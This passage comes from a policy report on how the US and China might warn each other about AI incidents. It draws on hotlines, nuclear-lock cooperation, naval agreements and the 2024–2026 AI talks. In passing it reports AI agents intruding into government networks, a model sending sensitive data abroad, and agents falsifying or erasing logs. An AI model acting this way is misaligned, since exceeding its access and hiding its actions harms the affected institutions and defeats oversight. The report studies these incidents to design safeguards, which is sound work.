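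The country that needs the warning may be the one whose AI went wrong. Bessent told Brown that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. In a case like this, a warning from Washington would help Beijing stop the leak but would also confirm that an American company had received the data. A notification rule limited to harm done by the notifying country's own systems would not cover such a case.

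The officials who apply the threshold should have little discretion. If they decide case by case, each notice becomes a political act, and the foreign ministry, the intelligence services and the president's staff will all want to influence it. With a fixed trigger, a duty officer can send the notice because the rules require it, and the rival has less reason to suspect a hidden purpose.

### Sending and receiving a warning

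Triolo expects each government to need technical staff for this work, either in its existing AI safety institute or in a new regulator. Trade officials now run the dialogue. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while Washington divides AI policy among several bodies. An American duty officer could therefore reach the wrong Chinese office, or one with no authority over the affected network. Each government would need to name a desk and staff it day and night.

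Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last label is especially useful because the sender can use it before establishing the cause. Jiang has in mind a case where one country's automated defences respond to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A civilian desk could use the same labels.

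For an intrusion like the one in Australia, the sender could give the time of entry, the portal's address, the files the agent opened, the servers it used and whether the company had stopped it. The sender would leave out the model's name and instructions, and would explain how the agent got in only if the receiver needed that to fix the vulnerability. Shen Yi, an internet governance scholar at Fudan, told Global Times that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Both sides would also have to keep notices confidential to protect the receiver. China, for example, would not want Washington to announce that a Chinese ministry had left its files exposed. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

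The receiver then has to confirm who sent the message. A telephone call is weak evidence of this because AI can imitate an official's voice, but encrypted text with codes agreed in advance is much harder to fake. Regular tests also help by revealing faults before an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and its operators exchange test messages around the clock for this reason. The line has always carried written messages, which are slower than speech but easier to translate accurately. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), an American working paper of December 1962 had proposed the line as a way to reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

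An AI channel should also not depend on networks that an AI incident could disable. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, warns that existing lines may fail in the conflicts they are meant to control, including during cyber operations.

A genuine message can still get lost inside the receiving government. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators thought might be a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase. Two rival governments would need to rehearse the whole route of an AI warning, from the foreign duty desk to the engineers who can block an intruder.

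Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says Chinese officials do not want to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. Junior officers have little freedom to act. The channel could allow for this by acknowledging a message separately from answering it. A duty officer in Beijing would confirm only that the message had arrived, and Chinese engineers could start blocking the listed servers at once, while the leadership decided on a political answer.

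How confident the receiver must be in a warning depends on the cost of acting on it and the harm that acting would prevent. The receiver should act when qH > c, where q is the probability that the warning is true, H is the harm prevented if it is true and c is the cost of acting. If a search of hospital networks costs $100,000 and could prevent $50 million of damage, the receiver should search when the warning has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being true. If the receiver would have to shut down part of a power grid at a cost of $200 million to prevent $1 billion of damage, the threshold is 20 per cent.

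The hardest request to accept is one not to retaliate. A government that believes a false claim of accident during a real attack may lose the chance to defend itself, so c, the harm from misplaced trust, could be enormous. Accepting that an intrusion into a nuclear command network was a mistake therefore takes far more trust than acting on a warning about a criminal group or a stray research agent, which takes very little.

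### The Medicare delay between rivals

Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health portal on 18 June and Chinese engineers had spotted it two weeks later. They would have seen an intruder operating from American servers, opening official files and, if it behaved like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, falsifying logs. Beijing might have treated this as espionage and tried to work out why American spies wanted health statistics. By 10 September, Chinese officials could have spent ten weeks acting on that belief, perhaps by publicly accusing Washington or breaking into an American network in return, and a notice sent then would have looked like an excuse.

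The timing would also have caused trouble, because Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's reported disclosure. American officials might have wanted to hold the notice until the visit was over, and Chinese officials might have suspected Washington of timing it to influence the talks. A deadline would remove the choice of when to send it. If the company had discovered the entry on 1 August and taken the full 15 days that California allows, and the government had passed the warning on within three more days, Beijing would have heard by 19 August. That is still 62 days after the entry, 44 of them before the company knew about it.

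A shorter deadline would therefore help less than better detection. Laboratories that recorded and reviewed what their agents did outside the test environment could have found the intrusion in days. Each government could require this at home, and a common standard for how long companies keep the records would make it easier to answer the other side's questions.

### What earlier agreements required

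Ruhl takes the 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement as a model for AI. The agreement is one of several arrangements under which rivals have told each other about dangerous events or places.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Content | Military matters | Use in bad times and latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained or unauthorised event that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems | An immediate notice, with no fixed list of facts | The whole subject | Little public record of use; no expiry date |
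| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radiation that could cross a border and endanger people in another state | Time, place and nature of the accident, then details of the release | Weapons accidents are voluntary | Russia denied causing a radioactive cloud in 2017; over 120 parties |
| US–Soviet missile-launch agreement, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine | Date, launch area and impact area, at least 24 hours ahead | Covers test launches but not missile designs | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue the notices |
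| India–Pakistan exchange of nuclear site lists, under a 1988 agreement | 1 January each year | Names and locations of nuclear facilities | Leaves out the weapons themselves | Every year since 1992, including January 2026 |
| China's message to NASA, 2025 | A predicted close approach between satellites | Which side would move its satellite | None | A single known contact, with no published agreement |

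The 1971 agreement shows that two rivals can promise to report accidents with their most secret weapons. It covers only events that carry a risk of nuclear war, and neither government would gain by letting the other misread such an event. It also requires notice when warning systems detect objects they cannot yet identify. This requirement is the closest precedent for an AI notice marked "still under investigation".

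Ruhl would extend the model to advance notice of large AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as the 1971 agreement provides for notice of missile launches. The analogy is weak because the other side's satellites will see a missile launch anyway, so announcing it reveals little. A training run is much easier to conceal, and a rival would learn from the notice when to expect a new model and how much computing power a laboratory had. Ruhl also pointed out that American companies already had to notify their own government of large training runs under Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force.

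The 1986 convention is closer to a civilian safety channel. Governments drafted it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union admitted only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A state must notify countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A separate article permits, but does not require, notification of accidents with nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and the United States, declared that they intended to report such accidents anyway. AI negotiators could copy this structure by requiring notice of civilian incidents and allowing notice of military ones. They would not have to settle what counts as military AI, and either side could still use the channel in an emergency.

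The convention also has a weakness that an AI channel would share, which is that a state's duty to notify doesn't guarantee that it will. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No government gave notice or admitted to being the source. Scientists used wind data and the stations' measurements to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. An accident at an AI company may leave much less evidence than the ruthenium did.

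Washington and Beijing are also unlikely to send their notices through an international agency. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A direct line between two capitals is quicker to set up, but no neutral body would then record who had reported what.

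The missile-launch agreement has worked during a war, when Russia and the United States had almost no trust in each other. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon confirmed that Moscow had warned it shortly beforehand through the channel for nuclear risks. The Kremlin said the warning was sent automatically 30 minutes before the launch, although the agreement did not cover missiles of that range. The attack was just as hostile with the warning, but American officers were less likely to mistake the missile for the start of a nuclear war, which Russia also wanted to avoid.

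India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every year to support that promise. They kept doing so through the 1999 Kargil war, the military standoff of 2001–02 and the fighting of May 2025. Diplomats hand over the lists on a fixed day and nobody has to discuss them, so neither side can present the exchange as a concession, and skipping a year would itself cause alarm.

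But reliable routine notices do not guarantee a warning in an emergency. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The Indian government took two days to acknowledge this publicly. The two militaries had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. Indian officials may have been unsure what had happened or ashamed of it, and both are likely after an AI accident.

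A NASA official said that China's space agency contacted NASA in 2025 after noticing that a Chinese satellite and a NASA satellite might come close to each other. The Chinese agency asked NASA not to move its satellite and offered to move its own. The official called it the first such contact. It did not rest on a treaty or a published agreement, and the two agencies had hardly any working relationship because American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011. The message required little trust, because NASA could track both satellites itself and see whether the Chinese one had moved. A state warned about a software flaw can also check the warning itself, but it usually can't check a warning about a terrorist's conversations with a chatbot, because only the company has the transcript.

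### The unanswered call of 2023

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the military line. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

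In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly used the hotline to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Ruhl describes this as one of the few publicly known cases in which a hotline seems to have reduced tension between the two countries. He admits that the effect of hotlines in general is hard to assess, because governments classify most crisis messages and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

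In 2020 Milley offered reassurance that the Chinese military wanted. Austin, by contrast, called just after US forces had shot down a Chinese aircraft, and taking the call might have looked like accepting the shootdown. Refusing it was an easy way to show anger. China has treated military talks the same way, suspending the regular meetings on safety at sea in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

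Relations were better in late 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese militaries discussed crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, about two weeks before they met in Shanghai to discuss encounters at sea. But these meetings took place in a calm month, so they don't show whether China would answer a call in a crisis.

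An AI channel would be less exposed to this problem if it carried written notices that needed no reply. Even if a minister refused to come to the telephone, the Chinese government would gain nothing by refusing to read a list of servers that are attacking its hospitals. The problem would remain for messages that require an answer, such as a question about who is behind an intrusion or a request to stop it. Those are the messages that matter most when the two sides are close to a fight.

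### Lies, confessions and intelligence

The balloon affair also shows how hard it is to believe a claim of accident. The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023. China explained the flight only on 3 February, the day after the Pentagon made it public. China expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. The United States insisted that it was a spy balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing. In June the Pentagon said it believed the balloon had not collected information while crossing the United States. Whether or not the wind had blown the balloon off course, China's explanation would have been more persuasive if it had come before the Pentagon's announcement.

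A government's claim that an incident was an accident should reassure a rival only if a guilty government would be less likely to make it than an innocent one. Suppose the rival initially sees a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. It thinks a government that attacked deliberately would claim an accident 90 per cent of the time, while one that had a real accident would admit it only 60 per cent of the time, out of embarrassment. On receiving the claim alone, the rival should raise its estimate that the intrusion was deliberate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent.

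The result changes if the sender adds something that a real attacker would be very reluctant to reveal, such as the addresses of all the servers that control the agent. Suppose an attacker would reveal these 5 per cent of the time and a government reporting an accident 50 per cent of the time. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.40), or about 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a notice should help the victim stop the attack as well as describe it. A binding duty to report would also help, because if innocent governments almost always report their accidents, claiming an accident no longer looks suspicious in itself and staying silent looks more so.

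A government could also send a false warning to waste a rival's time or to make it switch off a useful system. Engineers can test many technical warnings before acting on them, and rivals would soon ignore warnings from a government that had sent several false alarms. A single well-timed lie is harder to guard against. The receiver can best protect itself by taking minor precautions on a warning alone and demanding more evidence before doing anything major.

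An honest notice can also harm the sender, because the rival may use it in propaganda, in a lawsuit or as grounds for sanctions. The sender has to weigh this against the harm of being caught hiding the incident. If being caught would be five times as damaging as reporting, the sender should report whenever it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of discovery. The chance will usually be higher than that if an AI agent has left obvious traces on a Chinese network, but it may be lower if the agent erased its logs. Governments therefore have the most reason to hide the incidents that most need reporting.

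The two governments could make reporting an incident less risky by agreeing that sending a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish a notice without the other's consent. These promises require some trust, because either side could leak a notice if relations worsened. A government that leaked would probably receive fewer notices afterwards, which gives it some reason not to leak if it values them.

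The worry about intelligence applies to both sender and receiver. A warning that explains how an AI agent broke in may reveal an unrepaired software flaw. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and Western researchers suspect that the reports also reach Chinese intelligence. American agencies keep some of the flaws they discover secret for their own use. Either government would therefore hesitate to describe a flaw fully before a fix was available, even when the victim needed the description to defend itself.

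Notices would also reveal more as they accumulated. After a few years of honest reporting, Beijing would know how often American companies lost control of their systems, what kinds of targets the systems reached, and how long the companies took to notice. If China sent far fewer notices over the same period, American officials could not easily tell whether Chinese companies had fewer accidents, detected fewer, or were hiding them.

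## What happened when earlier rivals cooperated on safety?

The United States and its nuclear rivals have at times cooperated on more than accident warnings. American scientists helped their Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts secure weapons and bomb material, and the American navy agreed with the Soviet and Chinese navies on how to handle dangerous encounters at sea. Some of these efforts lasted decades, while others collapsed within a few years.

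### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being detonated without the right code. American laboratories developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept thousands of warheads in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by only a few American soldiers. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962. His officials also wanted Moscow to learn about the locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as deadly to Americans as an authorised one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described them in a public speech.

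Sharing the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons took almost no trust, even though the subject was entirely military. McNaughton gave away no wiring diagrams, and knowing that a lock exists does not help an enemy open it or build a better bomb. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its own weapons, but it's hard to say how much the American hints contributed, because Soviet leaders already kept their warheads under very tight control.

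The United States refused when China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, according to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, one of his predecessors, brought the request home after visiting China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen in 1982. The Department of Energy told Agnew that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, which was at least debatable. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping countries without them to make them, but locks are not weapons, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear power. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

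Washington helped the Soviet Union rather than China, which is hard to explain by trust between governments. In 1962 the Americans and Soviets had just come close to nuclear war, while in 1982 the United States and China were cooperating against Moscow. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a better explanation in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which uses archives and interviews to compare American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the safety technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a short briefing. More advanced methods, such as building a lock so deep into a warhead that nobody can bypass it, depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up more by working together than by reading. To share it, scientists need repeated contact and enough trust to discuss their problems without giving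 away designs.

Four cases can't settle the question, because several things changed at once. When American and Chinese weapons scientists lost contact in 1999, distrust between their governments was also growing, and either change could explain why the United States never helped with warhead safety. Still, Ding's distinction fits the events of 1962 and 1982 better than a rule that trust must come first.

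The country receiving help may need trust as well. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials considered how to make Pakistan's nuclear arsenal safer, but Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American-made locks would hide a switch for disabling the weapons. Advice and training were easier to accept because Pakistani engineers could judge them for themselves.

RAND concludes from the history of these locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. If a government waits for an AI emergency before letting its scientists meet the other side's, the two groups may not be able to work together quickly enough.

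### American and Russian laboratories

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together while their governments were still rivals. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the force of an American nuclear test in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments wanted to know whether each could check that the other kept its tests below an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Each had to let the other's specialists bring instruments onto a secret test site.

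The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left its nuclear laboratories short of money. Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992. American and Russian scientists started with joint experiments in basic physics, such as using explosives to produce very strong magnetic fields. They then worked on methods of counting, guarding and transporting nuclear material and, under a 1994 agreement, on the safety and security of warheads. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, credit this cooperation with reducing the dangers from scattered weapons, poorly guarded material and underemployed scientists.

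The two sides made little attempt to keep military matters out of their cooperation. The laboratories designed weapons, and much of the material that needed protection belonged to the weapons programme. The two sides protected their secrets by excluding warhead designs from the cooperation.

Hecker considers scientific research "always the best place to start" when building trust, and his main evidence is the work American and Russian scientists did together. They worked as equals. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so neither side had to suspect the other of coming only to learn. But the United States also paid for much of the work. A Russian laboratory that struggled to pay its staff had good reason to welcome foreign visitors, whatever its scientists thought of them. The United States had its own reason to pay for fences and alarms, since thieves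 could have sold stolen plutonium to anyone.

These friendships did not protect the programme when relations between the governments broke down after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Both governments cut back their nuclear cooperation. Russia ended most of the joint security work on its territory at the end of that year and suspended an agreement on nuclear research in 2016. Russian sites could keep the equipment and methods they had gained, but American specialists could no longer see whether anyone was maintaining them.

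### American and Chinese laboratories

Contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists grew out of civilian physics. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos with a scientific delegation in 1978, and over the next 12 years he arranged for Americans to see some of China's most secret nuclear sites. Five Americans visited the Lop Nur test site in June 1990. According to Hecker, two were weapons scientists and three were associated with American intelligence analysis. Pan reports in *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* that what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely. Such visits therefore also served as intelligence work, and China had good reason to suspect this.

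Hecker went to China in 1994 because he was worried about the security of its nuclear material. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. The designs apparently did not rule out a nuclear explosion if a warhead's conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point. Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might by then have given China the help with locks that Washington had refused.

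The scientists got on well. The Chinese proposed eight fields for joint work, from lasers to the control of nuclear material, and showed particular interest in making weapons safer. But they were not fully open, and Hecker learned only later that his hosts' organisation had carried out a nuclear test during the week of his visit in October 1994.

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and work towards weapons safety, as in Russia, but the State Department limited the programme to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping track of nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies supervised it. Its most important event took place in June 1998, when a civilian institute in Beijing hosted a week-long demonstration of how different technologies could work together to protect nuclear material.

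Washington had largely followed the approach that advocates of separate safety talks recommend, choosing a subject that exposed few secrets and reduced a danger to both countries. In Hecker's view, it lost its close ties with China's weapons scientists as a result, and they were the people responsible for the warheads that worried him. The programme ended despite this caution.

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China held secret information about American warheads, including the one on the most modern American submarine-launched missiles. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design secrets, and the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. According to Brandt and Hecker, the committee also alleged that China was using exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories to gather intelligence. The Chinese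 laboratories then broke off direct contact.

China had obtained classified information by spying. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that the information had probably sped up parts of China's weapons development, though China was more likely to have used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, but he ran the laboratory for much of the period in question and has an interest in the answer. The panel also said laboratory contacts might benefit safety and urged the government to assess them separately, but Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

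By 2004 both sides wanted to resume the exchanges between their weapons laboratories, but Chinese pride was an obstacle. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's warhead development, asked for an American letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get Bush administration officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Chinese colleagues told Hecker that the Cox report had convinced many people in China that the country's celebrated weapons designers owed their success to theft. The designers felt humiliated and wanted Washington to clear their names. Washington never did so, and the exchanges did not resume.

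### The Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security

Civilian cooperation continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2010 China promised to build a national centre for training people to protect nuclear material. The two governments agreed in January 2011 to build it together, and it opened near Beijing in 2016. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, writes that the centre trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smugglers.

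The project required little trust. Washington had to believe that China wanted better-guarded reactors, and China had to accept American advice on civilian sites. Hecker believes the benefits also reached China's weapons facilities, because their staff learned from the civilian institutes, but he admits that Americans don't know how much of the advice they adopted.

The centre still operates, but NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security. Pan describes a wider change in 2018, when the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. American officials cited technology theft and feared that China would use reactor designs to power warships. Official talks on keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists stopped too, although few nuclear subjects are further from military rivalry. Thorpe explains that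 when relations are bad, any diplomatic event can turn into a contest, even if its subject is unrelated to the dispute.

On 28 and 29 July 2026, while official talks on nuclear security were suspended, American and Chinese specialists met at the centre for an unofficial (Track II) dialogue that has been held several times since 2018. They agreed that people should stay involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI. They also discussed a military question, and both delegations said that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities.

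An earlier unofficial programme shows how such contact can help. From 2004 Hecker tried to interest Chinese colleagues in nuclear terrorism, which they regarded as a foreign problem. It took several visits, and accounts of the American experience after September 2001, to persuade them that China needed to prepare. Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 until the pandemic halted them in 2020, covering how terrorists might use radioactive material and what a good defence would need to do. According to Brandt and Hecker, the organisers focused on threats and requirements partly to avoid transferring sensitive technology, and they assumed that China could build any equipment it needed.

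Unofficial talks have not made up for the loss of official cooperation. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, that covered several series of nuclear talks between experts and officials attending unofficially. Roberts found that the talks helped each side understand the other's terms and fears, but did not lead to lasting policy changes or do much to reduce mistrust.

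### Two agreements between navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. In May 1967 two Soviet ships scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

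The agreement forbids harassment such as mock attacks and shining searchlights at the bridges of the other side's ships. Each country normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval attachés in the two capitals pass on complaints. Officers meet every year to review what has happened, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* describes how the negotiators set no minimum distances between ships but left open the possibility of returning to the question. The agreement dealt entirely with military matters but did not require either side to give up any ships or weapons.

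The agreement didn't depend on good relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché about eight incidents involving the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). But neither country abandoned the agreement, and it was still in place between the United States and Russia in December 2023, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea, Information Warfare, and Other Hindrances*.

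The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Washington hoped it would prevent dangerous incidents, but it only committed the two sides to hold further talks, according to The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017). Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) lists further confrontations in 2001, 2009, 2013, 2014 and 2015. In December 2020 Chinese officers failed to appear for a video meeting under the agreement. Admiral Phil Davidson, the American commander in the region, called this evidence that China "does not honor its agreements" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2020). China's navy replied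 that the two sides had never agreed on what to discuss.

The 1972 agreement contained rules of conduct and the 1998 one did not, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the underlying dispute over American surveillance near China continued even after the United States and China adopted rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) blames that dispute for the poor results of the earlier meetings, where the two sides argued from different principles.

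Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, defends Washington's refusal to offer China an incidents-at-sea agreement like the one it made with the Soviet Union. One reason, reproduced in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, is that the Americans and Soviets both wanted their navies to be free to sail anywhere, while the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. Another is that China lacked a navy with global reach, so an agreement would have given it undeserved status. The second reason is out of date, since China now has more warships than any other country and sends them far from home.

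Differing interests explain the record better than differing levels of trust. American and Soviet ships met all over the world, so a captain who harassed the other side could expect similar treatment elsewhere. Near China, American ships and planes did most of the approaching. Chinese restraint would have made the American missions easier and gained China little. This may change as Chinese ships spend more time near other countries' coasts, even if trust between the two governments doesn't grow.

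The Soviet agreement also failed when the two sides disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two American warships in the Black Sea were claiming a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The two governments agreed on a common interpretation of that right the following year.

The 1998 agreement has still been somewhat useful. In November 2024 China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead, as Nghiên cứu Biển Đông reports in *U.S.-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*. Lower-ranking officers could continue the talks with less political attention. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, gives a similar reason for the speed of the 1971–72 negotiations, in which naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each. But a low profile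 gives limited protection, since China suspended the maritime talks in 2022.

AI accidents resemble the Soviet case in that American and Chinese AI agents could each stray into the other country's networks. Both governments would gain from rules on how to respond when that happens. A rule against all AI intrusions would be harder to agree on, because each government considers some of its own spying legitimate.

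### What part did trust play?

Trust among scientists and trust between governments had different effects, and in some of the cases neither was the main reason for cooperation.

| Case | Were military matters kept out? | Was trust a cause, an effect or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of weapon locks, United States to Soviet Union | No | Neither: Washington wanted Soviet weapons under firm control |
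| US–Russian laboratories | No, except for warhead designs | Both: early work built trust among scientists, which helped with later work |
| US–Chinese laboratories | Mostly, once the official programme began | An effect among scientists, but distrust between governments limited and ended the work |
| Center of Excellence | Yes | A modest cause: the two governments needed a working relationship |
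| 1972 naval agreement | No | Mostly neither: both navies were exposed to the same danger |
| 1998 naval agreement | No | Mostly neither: a conflict of interests limited the results |

These judgements are uncertain, particularly for the Russian laboratories. American money, Russian poverty and the end of the Cold War roughly coincided with the scientific friendships, so nobody can say how far the work would have gone without any one of them.

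China's relations with Russia show that trust may not lead to cooperation on safety. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s, and a Chinese laboratory chief wrote of their "deep friendship" in 2020. Yet when Hecker reviewed Russian publications, he found many joint projects in weapons-related science and little mention of nuclear safety, security or terrorism. The two sides may discuss these subjects in private. If they don't, it is probably because neither sees accidents or thefts in the other country as a pressing danger to itself, whereas the fear that Russian plutonium would be stolen drove much of the American effort.

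The six cases are also a poor sample of what happens when rivals try to cooperate. Historians know about them because the participants gave interviews, wrote memoirs or published agreements. China's request for locks might have remained unknown if Agnew had not described it in an interview. Other requests may have failed without leaving a public record, so the known cases probably make cooperation look more common than it was. The accounts also tend to come from people who ran the programmes, as Hecker did. Success is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents and thefts that the work prevented.

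Cooperation may also have been easier on nuclear weapons than it would be on AI. A warhead has no civilian version, and engineers could discuss how to lock one without making it more powerful. Often neither is true of AI. Governments owned the weapons laboratories or controlled their work, and could order their scientists to meet a rival's scientists. The most capable AI systems belong mainly to private companies, which would have to let their researchers talk to people who might be both foreign rivals and commercial competitors.

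## Have the US–China AI talks stayed apart from chips, Taiwan and military AI?

American and Chinese officials have held two official sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and they planned another for late November 2026. Since the talks resumed, they have apparently left American chip controls off the agenda. Leaving a subject off the agenda gives limited protection, because a government can still suspend talks over it. In 2022 China broke off work with the United States on climate change and drug trafficking after an American politician visited Taiwan. Military AI has come up mainly between the presidents, who have reached two understandings about it, one in writing and one, by the American account, in conversation.

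### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carries the Chinese ministry's account. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI, governed the technology and promoted its use in the economy. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, and it protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised concerns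 about the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides announced no agreement.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe Geneva as a meeting about military uses of AI that went wrong because the delegations did not match. They say Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Chinese account only partly fits this description. It lists no military subject, and it names China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants. On the American side, Center and Chhabra held policy posts. Military AI may well have come up, since a foreign ministry might leave it out of its summary, but the Chinese account does not support calling it the focus. The mismatch is more plausible at the top of the delegations. Yang's department handled the whole relationship with the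 United States, so he had good reason to bring up chips.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments made this public. At the time, Beijing was refusing both arms control talks and a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This counts against the idea that agreement on military AI has to wait until relations are good.

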